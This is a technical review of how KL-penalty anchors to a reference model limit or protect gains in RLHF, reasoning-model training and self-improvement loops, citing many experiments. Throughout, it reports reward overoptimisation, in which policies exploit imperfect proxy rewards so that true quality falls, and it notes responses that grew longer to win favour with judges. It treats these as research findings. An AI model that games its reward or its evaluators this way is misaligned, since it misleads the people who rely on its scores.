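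In this setting, the proxy determines the highest gold reward on the curve. An anchor that stops a run at that peak loses no true gain, and one that stops it slightly earlier loses little. But developers rarely have a gold reward with which to locate the peak, so they may set the anchor far too tight or too loose. The argument also assumes that the reward is imperfect. If an automatic check is rarely wrong, the curve may never turn down, and an anchor could limit real gains.

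In a loop, developers can also collect fresh labels and train a new proxy after each stage of training. Gao and colleagues calculated that if every new proxy had the same a and b, and the distances d added up, k stages could reach k times the peak gold reward, at k² times the KL divergence. They expected this to fail beyond some number of stages and did not test it.

In a related experiment with human judges, Bai and colleagues had trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from their base dataset and another using an equally large mixture that included responses from later policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. Better feedback on the responses a model gives after training has changed it can therefore raise the limit on gains without any change to the anchor.

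### Measurements with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how far a policy can usefully move when its proxy has learned from M comparisons. For a simplified model in which gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they proved that

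gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. The bound rises with the square root of K until K reaches log(1 + 2pM). Beyond that point, a looser anchor cannot raise it, because the comparisons contain too little information about which responses are better.

If p = 1, the useful divergence is at most 7.1 nats with 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats with 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises the bound on the gain by only 37%.

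Aouad and colleagues varied M over this range and recorded the peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is unclear from the smallest proxy's results. The team obtained their policies by best-of-n and by reweighting sampled responses according to the formula for the optimal anchored policy, so the results describe idealised policies and leave out training errors.

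Other measurements come from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward score. Its loss function contains a reference model and a β that play the same roles as in the standard objective. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements serve as the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

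Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used an online form of DPO for creative writing. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a proxy judge picked one, and the policy trained on the result with a frozen reference and β = 0.02. The gold ratings came from a 32-billion-parameter judge that the researchers had trained on Reddit votes.

In one run, the policy and the proxy judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. The policy's gold rating rose to 803 Elo points, then fell to 501 by step 460 even though the frozen anchor was in place throughout. On the usual Elo scale, the peak checkpoint would win about 85% of comparisons with the last checkpoint.

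A judge of the same size that gave its verdict without reasoning led to a peak of 961, even though it agreed with the gold judge less often on a fixed test set. Changing the reward raised the best result by 158 points at the same β. The gold judge agreed with the Reddit votes on only 79% of human-written pairs, and its reliability on stories from heavily trained policies is uncertain.

Divergence alone is not enough to determine whether a run has passed its peak. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examined training that replaces the reference model with a bonus for varied output. At similar divergences, a 2.8-billion-parameter model severely overoptimised, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models did not immediately collapse. Tighter limits on individual updates did not fix the problem in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, so replacing the anchor with early stopping and small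 updates may not always work as well as it did in 2022.

### Methods that may improve the curve

Some methods reportedly obtain more reward at the same distance, which would loosen the trade-off between anchoring and capability.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) modified DPO and two related methods to update the reference model during training. The researchers either copied the policy into the reference at fixed intervals or blended some of the policy's weights into it at every step. To compare the trade-off curves, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue data with several values of β, then had GPT-4 rate its responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness.

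Close to the initial model, frozen and moving anchors gave similar quality. Farther away, quality began to fall with a frozen anchor but kept rising with a moving one. Lowering β with a frozen anchor did not give the same benefit. The improvement was modest, since all the average ratings in the DPO comparison were between about 6.3 and 7.1 out of 10.

The proposed explanation is that DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so probability shifts to text unlike either. As training continues, the loss function flattens, which makes this shift hard to reverse. Resetting the reference model restores the loss function's curvature.

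The gains were larger on Llama-3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model judges responses to general instructions, resets raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 18.2% to 27.7%. When the starting model had already been trained to follow instructions, the rate rose only from 40.3% to 42.8%. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the frozen-anchor figures from an earlier paper whose set-up they had copied.

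The timing of the resets also mattered. In GPT-4 evaluations on the Pythia dialogue task, the frozen anchor beat resets every 64 steps by 51% to 30%, with the rest ties, but resets every 512 steps beat the frozen anchor by 42% to 34%. Yet the Llama-3 runs did well with resets every 32 steps, so the right interval may depend on the model. The best results with a moving anchor also came at a greater distance from the initial model.

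*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports a better trade-off between reward and divergence on three datasets when the reference lies between the current policy and the initial one. However, the paper plots the new method's divergence from this intermediate reference. A policy is usually closer to a reference that follows it than to the initial model, so part of the apparent advantage may come from how divergence was measured.

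In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) averaged weights at three stages. During training, the reference was a running average of the policy, with 1% of the policy's current weights mixed in after each step. The initial model's share of this average falls to 37% after 100 steps and below 1% after 500, so the anchor to the initial model gradually disappears. The researchers then merged several independently trained policies and averaged the merged model with the initial one. By varying the proportions in this last average, they could trace a reward-KL curve without more training, and they started the next round from a point on that curve.

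On Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, Ramé and colleagues' method achieved higher rewards than ordinary training at the same divergence from the starting model, but it required several training runs per round. These rewards were scores from a learned reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that improvements in such scores may not appear in the gold reward. Ramé and colleagues also found that their models outperformed other open models. This is better evidence of quality, but it does not compare policies at equal distances from the starting model.

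### Wasted divergence

Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, argue that much of a training run's KL divergence from the starting model does not help the task. They tested this on mathematics problems with a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 1,000 problems and trained a copy of the model, the teacher, on this fixed batch for dozens of steps under a weak constraint. They then trained a student from the original weights. The student's reward for each token was the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability and the original model's, so it was largest where the teacher had raised a token's probability most. Limits on each update kept the student close to the original model.

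The researchers then used the student as the starting model for the next batch and repeated both stages. They also trained models on successive batches without the second stage. The scores below are averages over three sets of competition problems.

| Model | Score | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.9 | 0 |
| Student, one batch | 71.1 | 0.010 |
| Teacher, one batch, closer checkpoint | 70.6 | 0.022 |
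| Teacher, one batch, farther checkpoint | 73.8 | 0.041 |
| Student, two batches | 73.6 | 0.026 |
| No student stage, two batches | 74.0 | 0.054 |
| Student, three batches | 76.4 | 0.037 |

These divergences are averages per token. At 0.04 nats per token, a 10,000-token solution has a total divergence of 400 nats, so the figures are not comparable with those from 2022.

After one batch, the student scored higher than the teacher checkpoint closer to the starting model, which had more than twice the student's divergence. The student also made 54% of the farther checkpoint's gain at a quarter of its divergence. That result alone would not show that the extra divergence was wasted, since a square-root curve gives half the gain at a quarter of the divergence. After two batches, the student almost matched the model trained without a student stage, at half that model's divergence. Much of the other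 models' divergence therefore brought no benefit on these tests. One of the three problem sets was also used to choose training settings, which may have inflated the scores somewhat.

Tightening the constraint on the teacher did not remove the waste, and it reduced the teacher's gain. On the problem set used for choosing settings, the base model scored 56.0, a teacher with β = 0.001 scored 67.6, and one with the stronger constraint of β = 0.01 scored only 61.0. But a student trained from the β = 0.01 teacher scored 65.1, so Chen and colleagues recovered most of the lost gain without loosening the teacher's constraint.

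The model still moved away from its starting point when training was more efficient. After six batches, with different training signals in the last three, the student scored 80.6 at a divergence of 0.073, nearly twice the first teacher's divergence. Movement that doesn't improve mathematics could also change how the model behaves on other tasks.

### Capability and disposition

Gao and colleagues noted that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without any gain. They also noted that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter behaviour with little divergence. A tight anchor therefore does not rule out a harmful change in disposition.

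Bai and colleagues conjectured that, in the region where reward is proportional to the square root of the divergence, the model is drawing more often on existing behaviour rather than learning new skills. They called this distinction "perhaps ill-defined" and did not test the conjecture.

Their own models illustrate how a single measure of distance from the starting model can combine different changes. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated responses to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Training had gone too far on harmlessness and probably not far enough on helpfulness, which is harder to learn than refusing. A stronger anchor to the starting model would have restrained learning of both. The researchers instead partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that called for helpful answers.

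## Experiments that train with and without the anchor

The most direct way to test how much an anchor limits gains is to run the same training with and without the KL penalty. Most published comparisons use verifiable rewards in mathematics or code. In several experiments the penalty held the model back, but in others the run without it broke down.

The runs without a penalty still limit large updates, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so the comparisons test only the effect of the pull toward a reference model.

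### Where the penalty reduced the gain

Li, Cao and colleagues (*CARE-RFT*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO. Without a penalty for moving away from the frozen initial model, its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from about 41% to 61%. With the penalty, it reached only 51%, so the anchor halved the gain.

The penalty also protected abilities that the reward did not measure. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions that people often get wrong, the score fell from about 49% to 35% without the penalty, but only to 48% with it. Li and colleagues also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 21 without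 the penalty and to 12.5 with it.

Part of the damage comes from how the reward assigns credit. Every token in a correct response gets the same credit, so a faulty step that happens to precede a correct answer becomes more likely. Similarly, a wrong answer counts against the sound steps that came before it. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained some models only on correct responses and others only on wrong ones:

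| Training signal | MATH, no penalty | MATH, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses only | 50% | 45% |
| Wrong responses only | 29% | 40% |
| Both | 61% | 51% |

When trained only against wrong responses, the model without a penalty ended 12 points below where it started, while the penalised one barely changed. Training against wrong responses lowers the probability of everything in them without indicating what should replace it, and the reference model supplies some of that information. So the same penalty on the same model can help or hurt the target score, depending on the training data.

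Li and colleagues attribute the loss on MATH to the shape of the penalty. The penalty's pull against a token grows with log(π/π_ref), which has no upper limit as the reference's probability approaches zero. Useful new reasoning may consist of steps that the reference finds unlikely, and there the penalty can outweigh the reward. Their alternative measures the policy's divergence from a mixture of the policy and the reference:

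KL( π ‖ α·π + (1 − α)·π_ref )

With α = 0.8, the pull against a token that has become more likely is at most 0.22 times β, however low the token's probability under the reference model, while the pull against making a token less likely has no limit. Models trained with this penalty matched the accuracy of models trained without a penalty and kept the base model's calibration.

The explanation has a weakness, because a logarithm grows slowly. If the policy makes a token a million times more likely than the reference did, log(π/π_ref) is only 13.8, so with a small β the reward would still outweigh the penalty. A lower β might therefore have recovered some of the lost accuracy without a new kind of penalty.

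*ARMOR* first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a penalty until its score on the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, peaked. It then resumed training from that checkpoint with the penalty strength β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0. With β = 0, the AIME score started falling immediately, although the model kept getting better at its training problems. The three smaller penalties only delayed this decline, while β = 1.0 prevented it but also stopped further progress.

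The decline occurred because the model had learned solution patterns that worked on the training problems but not on new ones. This can happen even with a verifiable reward. The reward in these runs was a check of the final answer, so a flawed proxy did not cause the decline.

When the researchers used the base model as the reference instead of the peak checkpoint, performance fell quickly. A policy that has moved far from the base model starts with a large penalty, and training can reduce that penalty by undoing what the policy has learned. This result suggests that adding a frozen anchor late in training can hurt performance, but it does not show what the same anchor would have done from the first step.

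The researchers finally stopped the AIME score from falling with a form of replay, in which they added one correct response from the reference model to every group of responses. They gained more by also optimising a mixture of the policy and the reference. These methods also tie the model to an earlier version, and they worked in this setting where the penalty had failed.

*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in agents that complete tasks in a computer terminal, often over more than 20 steps. Runs frequently collapsed after about 300 training steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the reward overall. The paper reports this in one sentence, without figures, so the size of either effect is unknown.

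They trained their final models without a penalty and improved stability in other ways, including larger groups of responses and more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. They also evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the best one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which they did not use to choose the checkpoint, their 9-billion-parameter model rose from 20.5% to 29.6%. If a developer can go back to a good checkpoint, a later collapse wastes computing time and rules out further progress, but it doesn't erase the earlier gain. In that case, a penalty that lowers the peak to soften the collapse isn't worth using.

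### An early lead that did not last

Which version looks better can depend on how long training lasts. Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts images, and tracked its score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures. The run without a penalty learned faster and led at most steps, but its score later began to fall while the penalised run's score kept rising slowly.

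The reported scores were 57.8% for the initial model, 60.5% with the penalty and 64.1% without it. These appear to be the best scores during training, so they don't reflect the later decline. The penalised model did better than the unpenalised one on general tests of image understanding. As in CARE-RFT, the penalty reduced the gain in the trained skill but preserved other skills.

Hong and colleagues then weakened the penalty only on correct responses to hard questions. If d is the share of the sampled responses that are wrong, they multiplied β by

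f(d) = 1 − exp( e·(d − 1) )

where e is the base of natural logarithms. A correct response to a question that the model got wrong once in eight attempts carries 91% of the full penalty. If seven of the eight attempts failed, the one correct response carries 29%. This matches the theory of the ceiling, in which a fixed β holds back rare successes much more than common ones.

The score on MathVista rose to 66.1%, above both the penalised and the unpenalised run, but this depended on the function used. With a straight line, f(d) = 1 − d, the score was 63.5%, slightly lower than without a penalty, and with a cubic function it was 64.6%. The researchers compared these functions on MathVista itself, so the advantage of the best one may be partly luck.

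### Runs that collapsed without a penalty

In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs a room contains or how far apart two objects are. Without the penalty (β = 0), training easily collapsed, but a penalty of only β = 0.0001 prevented this. With that penalty, the 2-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 23.3% to 35.4%.

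The evidence for the collapse is a curve of the format reward, which checks whether a response has the required structure. The best model was trained with a simpler prompt and no format reward, so the comparison does not show how it would have scored without a penalty. Liao and colleagues suggested that the penalty might matter because of the nature of spatial questions, but they did not test this.

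In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model to solve mathematics problems. It has a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active at a time. They started from a pretrained model and used no human examples of reasoning. The model earned one point for a correct final answer and another for using the required format.

In the first stage, Tang and colleagues tried to draw out long chains of reasoning, which the pretrained model rarely produced. Standard clipping ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since sampling. They instead limited the weight of such tokens but still trained on them, so that rare reasoning steps could quickly become common. They also gave longer responses more total weight and doubled the permitted length every 800 steps, from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000.

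This stage had a KL penalty with β = 0.0001. Every 400 steps, the latest checkpoint became the new reference, so the anchor moved, as in *Scaling Up RL*. After 3,600 steps, the model solved 84.2% of the problems in the 2026 AIME.

To save computing resources, Tang and colleagues tested the penalty on a smaller model from the same family, with 104 billion parameters. Without the penalty, the model's outputs lost variety and its reward eventually crashed. With the penalty, the outputs stayed varied and the reward rose steadily. The researchers did not repeat this comparison at a trillion parameters.

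A penalty this weak hardly changes which policy is best, so its benefit must have come from its effect on the path of training.

The researchers also compared several update rules on the 104-billion-parameter model. Among GRPO and two variants that put more weight on unlikely tokens, the rules that raised the reward faster were less stable. So whether a run needs an anchor depends partly on how aggressively the rest of the method changes the policy.

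Tang and colleagues returned to the pretrained weights between the first and second stages of reinforcement learning. They sampled several solutions to each problem from the trained model, kept the shortest correct one, and had the model mark redundant passages to remove. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model on these shortened solutions. This discarded the first-stage weights but kept much of what the model had learned. The score on the 2026 AIME rose to 88.1%.

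Tang and colleagues used no KL penalty in the second stage, reasoning that the model was now a strong starting point and that a penalty would needlessly restrict exploration. They also stopped giving longer responses more total weight. Training remained stable, and the AIME score rose to 92.5%. On IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, the score rose from 63.8% to 72.7%.

A final stage, also without a penalty, taught the model to work within three length limits. This slightly lowered the top AIME score, to 91.4%. The researchers attributed the drop to a shortage of very long training examples and interference between the three modes.

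The second stage shows that a very large model can make substantial progress without a penalty once training is stable. No second-stage run kept the penalty, so the results don't show whether it would have reduced that progress. The restart from pretrained weights, just before the penalty was removed, was also a kind of anchor.

One result in Ring-Zero resembles a ceiling. Early in training, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose and then levelled off, while its single-attempt accuracy kept improving. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model first discovers new ways of reasoning and then becomes more reliable at using the ones it has. Ring-Zero has no unpenalised run for comparison, so it is unclear whether the anchor contributed to the plateau.

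### A different divergence from the same model

The usual penalty does little to stop a policy from dropping correct responses it used to give. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different measure of distance from the initial model would better preserve those responses.

Their method, DPH-RL, first has the initial model attempt each problem eight times. Problems that it nearly always solves form an easy set, and the rest form a hard set. On the hard set, training follows the reward with no penalty. On the easy set, training ignores the reward and only penalises divergence from the initial model, using correct responses that this model produced in advance. One version uses the KL divergence with the initial model as the first argument, which in practice makes it a form of replay. Another uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution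 with the average of the two.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries, then tested it on new SQL problems and on mathematics, which was not part of the training. DAPO in the table below is a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens.

| Training | SQL, one attempt | SQL, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
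| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 52.4% |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0% | 69.0% | 52.6% |
| Usual KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, reference first | 60.4% | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 60.2% |

Both versions of DPH-RL improved the single-attempt score and pass@16 compared with training without a penalty. Neither restored pass@16 on SQL to its initial level, but both preserved almost all of the model's mathematical ability. The usual penalty improved pass@16 on SQL but left the model worse at mathematics than training without a penalty did. An anchor to the initial model can therefore fail to preserve that model's abilities on prompts outside the training set.

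Training on mathematics produced less dramatic results. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average pass@k rose from 65.4% to 67.7% with unpenalised GRPO, 68.0% with the usual penalty and 70.7% with the Jensen–Shannon version. With Llama, all methods ended below the initial model, but DPH-RL lost less than the others.

DPH-RL also exempts hard problems from the penalty and rehearses only correct responses, so these features, rather than the choice of divergence, could account for some of its advantage. When the researchers applied both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon penalty to all the SQL problems, Pass@16 rose to 76.6%, above the initial model, but the single-attempt score fell to 57.4%, below unpenalised GRPO. The improvement in both measures depended on exempting the hard problems from the penalty.

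The table below lists the main comparisons. Each gives the score for the run without the usual penalty first, then the score for the run with it.

| Source | Model and task | β | Target score, without → with | Other effects of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CARE-RFT* | Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | On or off | 61% → 51% | Better factual accuracy and calibration |
| *ARMOR* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 0.001 to 1.0 | Decline → later decline, or no progress at 1.0 | Stable only at 1.0 |
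| Ivison and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 9B, terminal tasks | Small | Lower reward with penalty | Milder collapse |
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, mathematics with images | On or off | 64.1% → 60.5% | Steadier training, better general abilities |
| *The Choice of Divergence* | Llama-3.1-8B, SQL | 0.01 | 58.5–60.0% → 60.0% | Higher pass@16, worse mathematics |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, spatial questions | 0.0001 | Collapse → stable training | Format reward stays high |
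| Tang and colleagues | 104-billion-parameter model, mathematics | 0.0001 | Reward crash → steady rise | Outputs stay varied |

The penalty made the clearest difference between success and failure in the two experiments with the smallest known β, so its strength alone does not predict whether it will help.

### How the penalty enters the update

Training programs differ in how they estimate the KL divergence from the policy's samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimates. If r is the reference's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's, they are

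K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 and K3 both have the correct average. In the earlier example, the reference gives answers A and B equally often, while the policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. K1 is 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B, while K3 is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B. Averaged over the policy's answers, each comes to 0.37 nats.

The same average can nevertheless lead to very different training. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward, or it can add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it. Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations with the initial model as a frozen reference:

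- **K1 in the reward** discourages A, which the policy gives too often, and encourages B. This produces the correct gradient on average, and training was stable.
- **K3 in the reward** penalises B much more than A, although the policy already gives B too rarely. It can therefore push the policy further from the reference. Training collapsed.
- **K1 in the loss** has a gradient that averages to zero, because probabilities must always sum to one. It adds noise without providing an anchor. Training was unstable at several values of β.
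- **K3 in the loss**, the form that GRPO made popular, has a biased gradient, but training was stable.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, with three random seeds for the final evaluations. Putting K1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, led to better results both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training set. Some reported failures of anchoring may therefore come from how it was implemented.

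The form of the estimate also affects the explanations for the other experiments. With K3 in the loss, the push against a sampled token is β · (1 − r), which never exceeds β. The unlimited penalty that CARE-RFT describes would therefore not arise, however low the token's probability under the reference model.

For a single token, the average gradient of K3 in the loss also equals the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy), which should help preserve responses that the reference gives often. But the samples come from the policy, so the penalty seldom acts on responses that the policy has nearly stopped giving. DPH-RL avoids this problem by using responses from the initial model.

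The researchers behind ARMOR blamed the weakness of the reverse KL divergence, which takes the policy as its first argument, but their main runs used the K3 estimate in the loss, where K3's gradient does not follow that divergence. They saw the same pattern with another estimate whose gradient does follow it. The source of the samples may therefore matter at least as much as the formula for the divergence.

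### Mismatch between sampling and training

Large training runs often use one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute updates. Because of rounding and other numerical differences, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The update depends on a ratio of probabilities, so these differences matter most for rare tokens. If one program assigns a token a probability of 0.1% and the other 0.2%, the ratio is off by a factor of two.

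The first stage of Ring-Zero was especially vulnerable to this problem because it put so much weight on rare tokens. In the 104-billion-parameter run without a KL penalty, the gap between the two programs kept growing until the reward crashed. The penalty kept the gap under control.

Tang and colleagues also tried to correct the ratio itself. Training collapsed within about 800 steps with the standard calculation and at about step 2,700 with an existing correction. It remained stable with their own method, which takes the numerator from the training program and the denominator from the sampling program so that the ratio reflects the actual difference between them. They concluded that the correction and the KL penalty together were the most important safeguards.

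Fine-tuning the pretrained model again also reduced the mismatch before the second stage, which helps explain why that stage did not need a penalty. Ivison and colleagues likewise reduced the mismatch with more precise arithmetic and an update rule that skips tokens on which the two programs disagree too much. A penalty can also relieve this problem, but that reason for keeping an anchor should weaken as the other methods improve.

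A related mismatch arises in asynchronous training, where sampling and updating happen at the same time, so the responses come from an older version of the policy. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty could stabilise this kind of training too. Some failures have causes other than mismatch. ARMOR's model kept improving on its training problems while its score on new problems fell, which points to poor generalisation rather than numerical trouble.

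### Limits of these comparisons

Most of the experiments report one result for each setting, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. On a 30-problem test such as the AIME, solving one more problem raises pass@k by 3.3 percentage points. Shah and colleagues, however, used three seeds, and *The Choice of Divergence* shows the variation over three runs for its main SQL results.

Several comparisons also try only one positive value of β. A lower score at that value shows that this particular penalty hurt performance, but another anchor might not. A fair test would tune β for the penalised run and choose the best checkpoint from each run. CARE-RFT, ARMOR, APO and DPH-RL each proposed a replacement for the usual penalty, so the researchers had more reason to tune the replacement than the usual penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* did vary the weight of the usual penalty, and found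 that above 0.02 the model no longer outperformed DAPO.

Short runs can hide both the drawbacks and the benefits of anchoring. In Ring-Zero, stopping after 500 steps would have missed the collapse at 800, and stopping after 2,000 would have missed the collapse at 2,700. None of the comparisons continues a penalised run long enough to show that it could never catch up with the best unpenalised checkpoint.

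Apart from Ring-Zero, the main comparisons used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Larger models may explore better and need less protection, or their longer responses may let more numerical errors accumulate. Most of the experiments also cover a single training run, whereas a self-improvement loop carries both gains and damage from one round into the next.

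## Results from repeated rounds of self-improvement

Most self-improvement loops gain a lot in the first round or two and little after that. Anchoring to the initial model could cause this, but so could a reward that stops separating good answers from bad ones, training data that becomes narrower each round, or a model that has already learned whatever it can find by sampling. The published loops use different kinds of anchor, so comparing them helps to tell these causes apart.

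### Restarting from the base model

In 2023, Singh and colleagues ran a self-improvement loop called ReST-EM on PaLM 2. On competition mathematics, most of the improvement on test problems came in the first round. On programming problems, the test score fell in the second round. Scores on the training problems kept rising, and the researchers suspected that the model was overfitting to a small set of problems.

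*Better, Faster* (2026) found the same pattern in a longer test. It ran STaR and ReST-EM for five rounds with Qwen2.5-1.5B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and the accuracy of both rose and then declined. The paper suggests this happens because these loops collect far more correct solutions to easy questions than to hard ones. With the paper's own method, which gathers more solutions to hard questions, accuracy improved through all five rounds, although the gains shrank.

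ReST-EM restarts from the base weights every round, so its decline cannot come from weights drifting further each time. The method succeeded with better-balanced data, which suggests that the restart was not the main obstacle.

### Human data as the target

SPIN, a loop that Chen, Deng and colleagues described in the 2024 paper *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, by design cannot take a model beyond its dataset, however many rounds it runs. In each round, the model answers prompts that already have answers in the dataset. Training then makes the dataset's answers more likely and the model's own answers less likely, with the previous round's model as the reference. The researchers proved that training stops exactly when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's, because the two can then no longer be told apart.

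The experiment started from a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, whose average score on six benchmarks was 58.1. Over four rounds, the average rose to 60.8, 62.1, 63.0 and 63.2. In the theory, the target is human data, but ChatGPT wrote the dialogues used in this experiment, so in practice the model was approaching the output of a stronger model.

The shrinking gains fit the theory, but they are weak evidence that the target is the cause, because loops without such a target slow down in much the same way.

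### Mixing in original data

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (ICLR 2025) introduced a loop called DICE. A model trained with DPO implicitly assigns a reward to every response, based on how much more likely the response is under the model than under its reference. DICE uses this reward to rank the model's own responses, then trains on the resulting pairs mixed with some of the original preference data, a technique called replay. Over two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by more than 8 percentage points for each model tested, though two rounds are too few to show where the gains end.

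Other loops used no original data. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions and another, the Solver, answers them. The Challenger gets the highest reward for questions that the Solver answers correctly about half the time. Because there is no answer key, the loop treats the Solver's most common answer as correct.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the R-Zero paper, reports that R-Zero soon plateaued. The variety of its questions, measured by the range of word pairs, fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. The measure then recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long. Longer questions also made the Solver fail more often, so the Challenger could make its questions harder without requiring better reasoning.

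The remedy, R-Few, adds 1% to 5% of a dataset of 232,000 questions collected from the web. R-Few gives the Challenger up to five of these questions as examples before it writes a new one, and trains the Solver on the web questions alongside the synthetic ones. The scores below are averages over nine benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
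| R-Few, 1% of the data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| All of the data, no self-play | 54.3 | 56.0 |

In R-Few, question length and variety stayed stable over ten alternations between the Challenger and the Solver. Tying the loop to outside data raised the final score, but the data also gave the model new information, so the result does not isolate the effect of holding the model near its starting point. R-Few also applied a KL penalty with β = 0.01 to both copies of the model. Without knowing the β used in the R-Zero runs, we cannot tell whether the penalty contributed to the difference between R-Few and R-Zero.

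A loop can also anchor the model that writes the questions and leave the Solver free to change. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) never trains the question writer. It uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to work out which questions a trained Challenger would be most likely to write, then approximates that distribution by generating, mutating and selecting questions from a frozen model. The Solver's reasoning scores were competitive with R-Zero's, in less than half the training time. By contrast, R-Few's mathematics average with the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 71.0 to 68.0 when the researchers did not train the Challenger. Freezing the question writer seems to do little harm if the loop can still select suitable questions another way.

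### Replacing the reference each round

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues used Llama 2 70B both to write several responses to each prompt and to score them. DPO then trained the model to prefer the best response to the worst. The reference model in each round was the model from the previous round. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.9% after initial training on human data, 15.4% after one round of self-training and 20.4% after two.

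These gains were still growing when the experiment ended, as expected from the calculation for a moving anchor. But the responses also more than doubled in length, and judges in such tests tend to favour longer answers. DICE, which followed a few months later, corrected for length.

Newer loops can replace the reference gradually. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a teacher model writes problems, checks its own solutions and guides a student at each token. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and both models carry over between rounds. The averaging filters out changes that do not persist across many batches. Any persistent error in the student still passes to the teacher, which supplies the targets, the problems and the checks.

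### A stalled run that resumed after a reset

NVIDIA's prolonged-training project, ProRL, provides the most direct observation of an anchor stalling a run. *Scaling Up RL* describes the training in detail. The initial model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason from the outputs of a much larger one. The training set contained 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following, all of which could be checked automatically. The KL penalty coefficient β was 0.0001.

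As training continued, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the policy updates shrank. The researchers responded with "hard resets", replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and resetting the optimiser. They did this when validation scores fell or stopped rising, over a sequence of eight runs.

The first reset gives the cleanest comparison. Training became unstable toward the end of the first run, and validation scores fell. When the researchers extended this run, its score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. Validation scores continued to improve when they instead reset the reference model and the optimiser, keeping all other settings the same.

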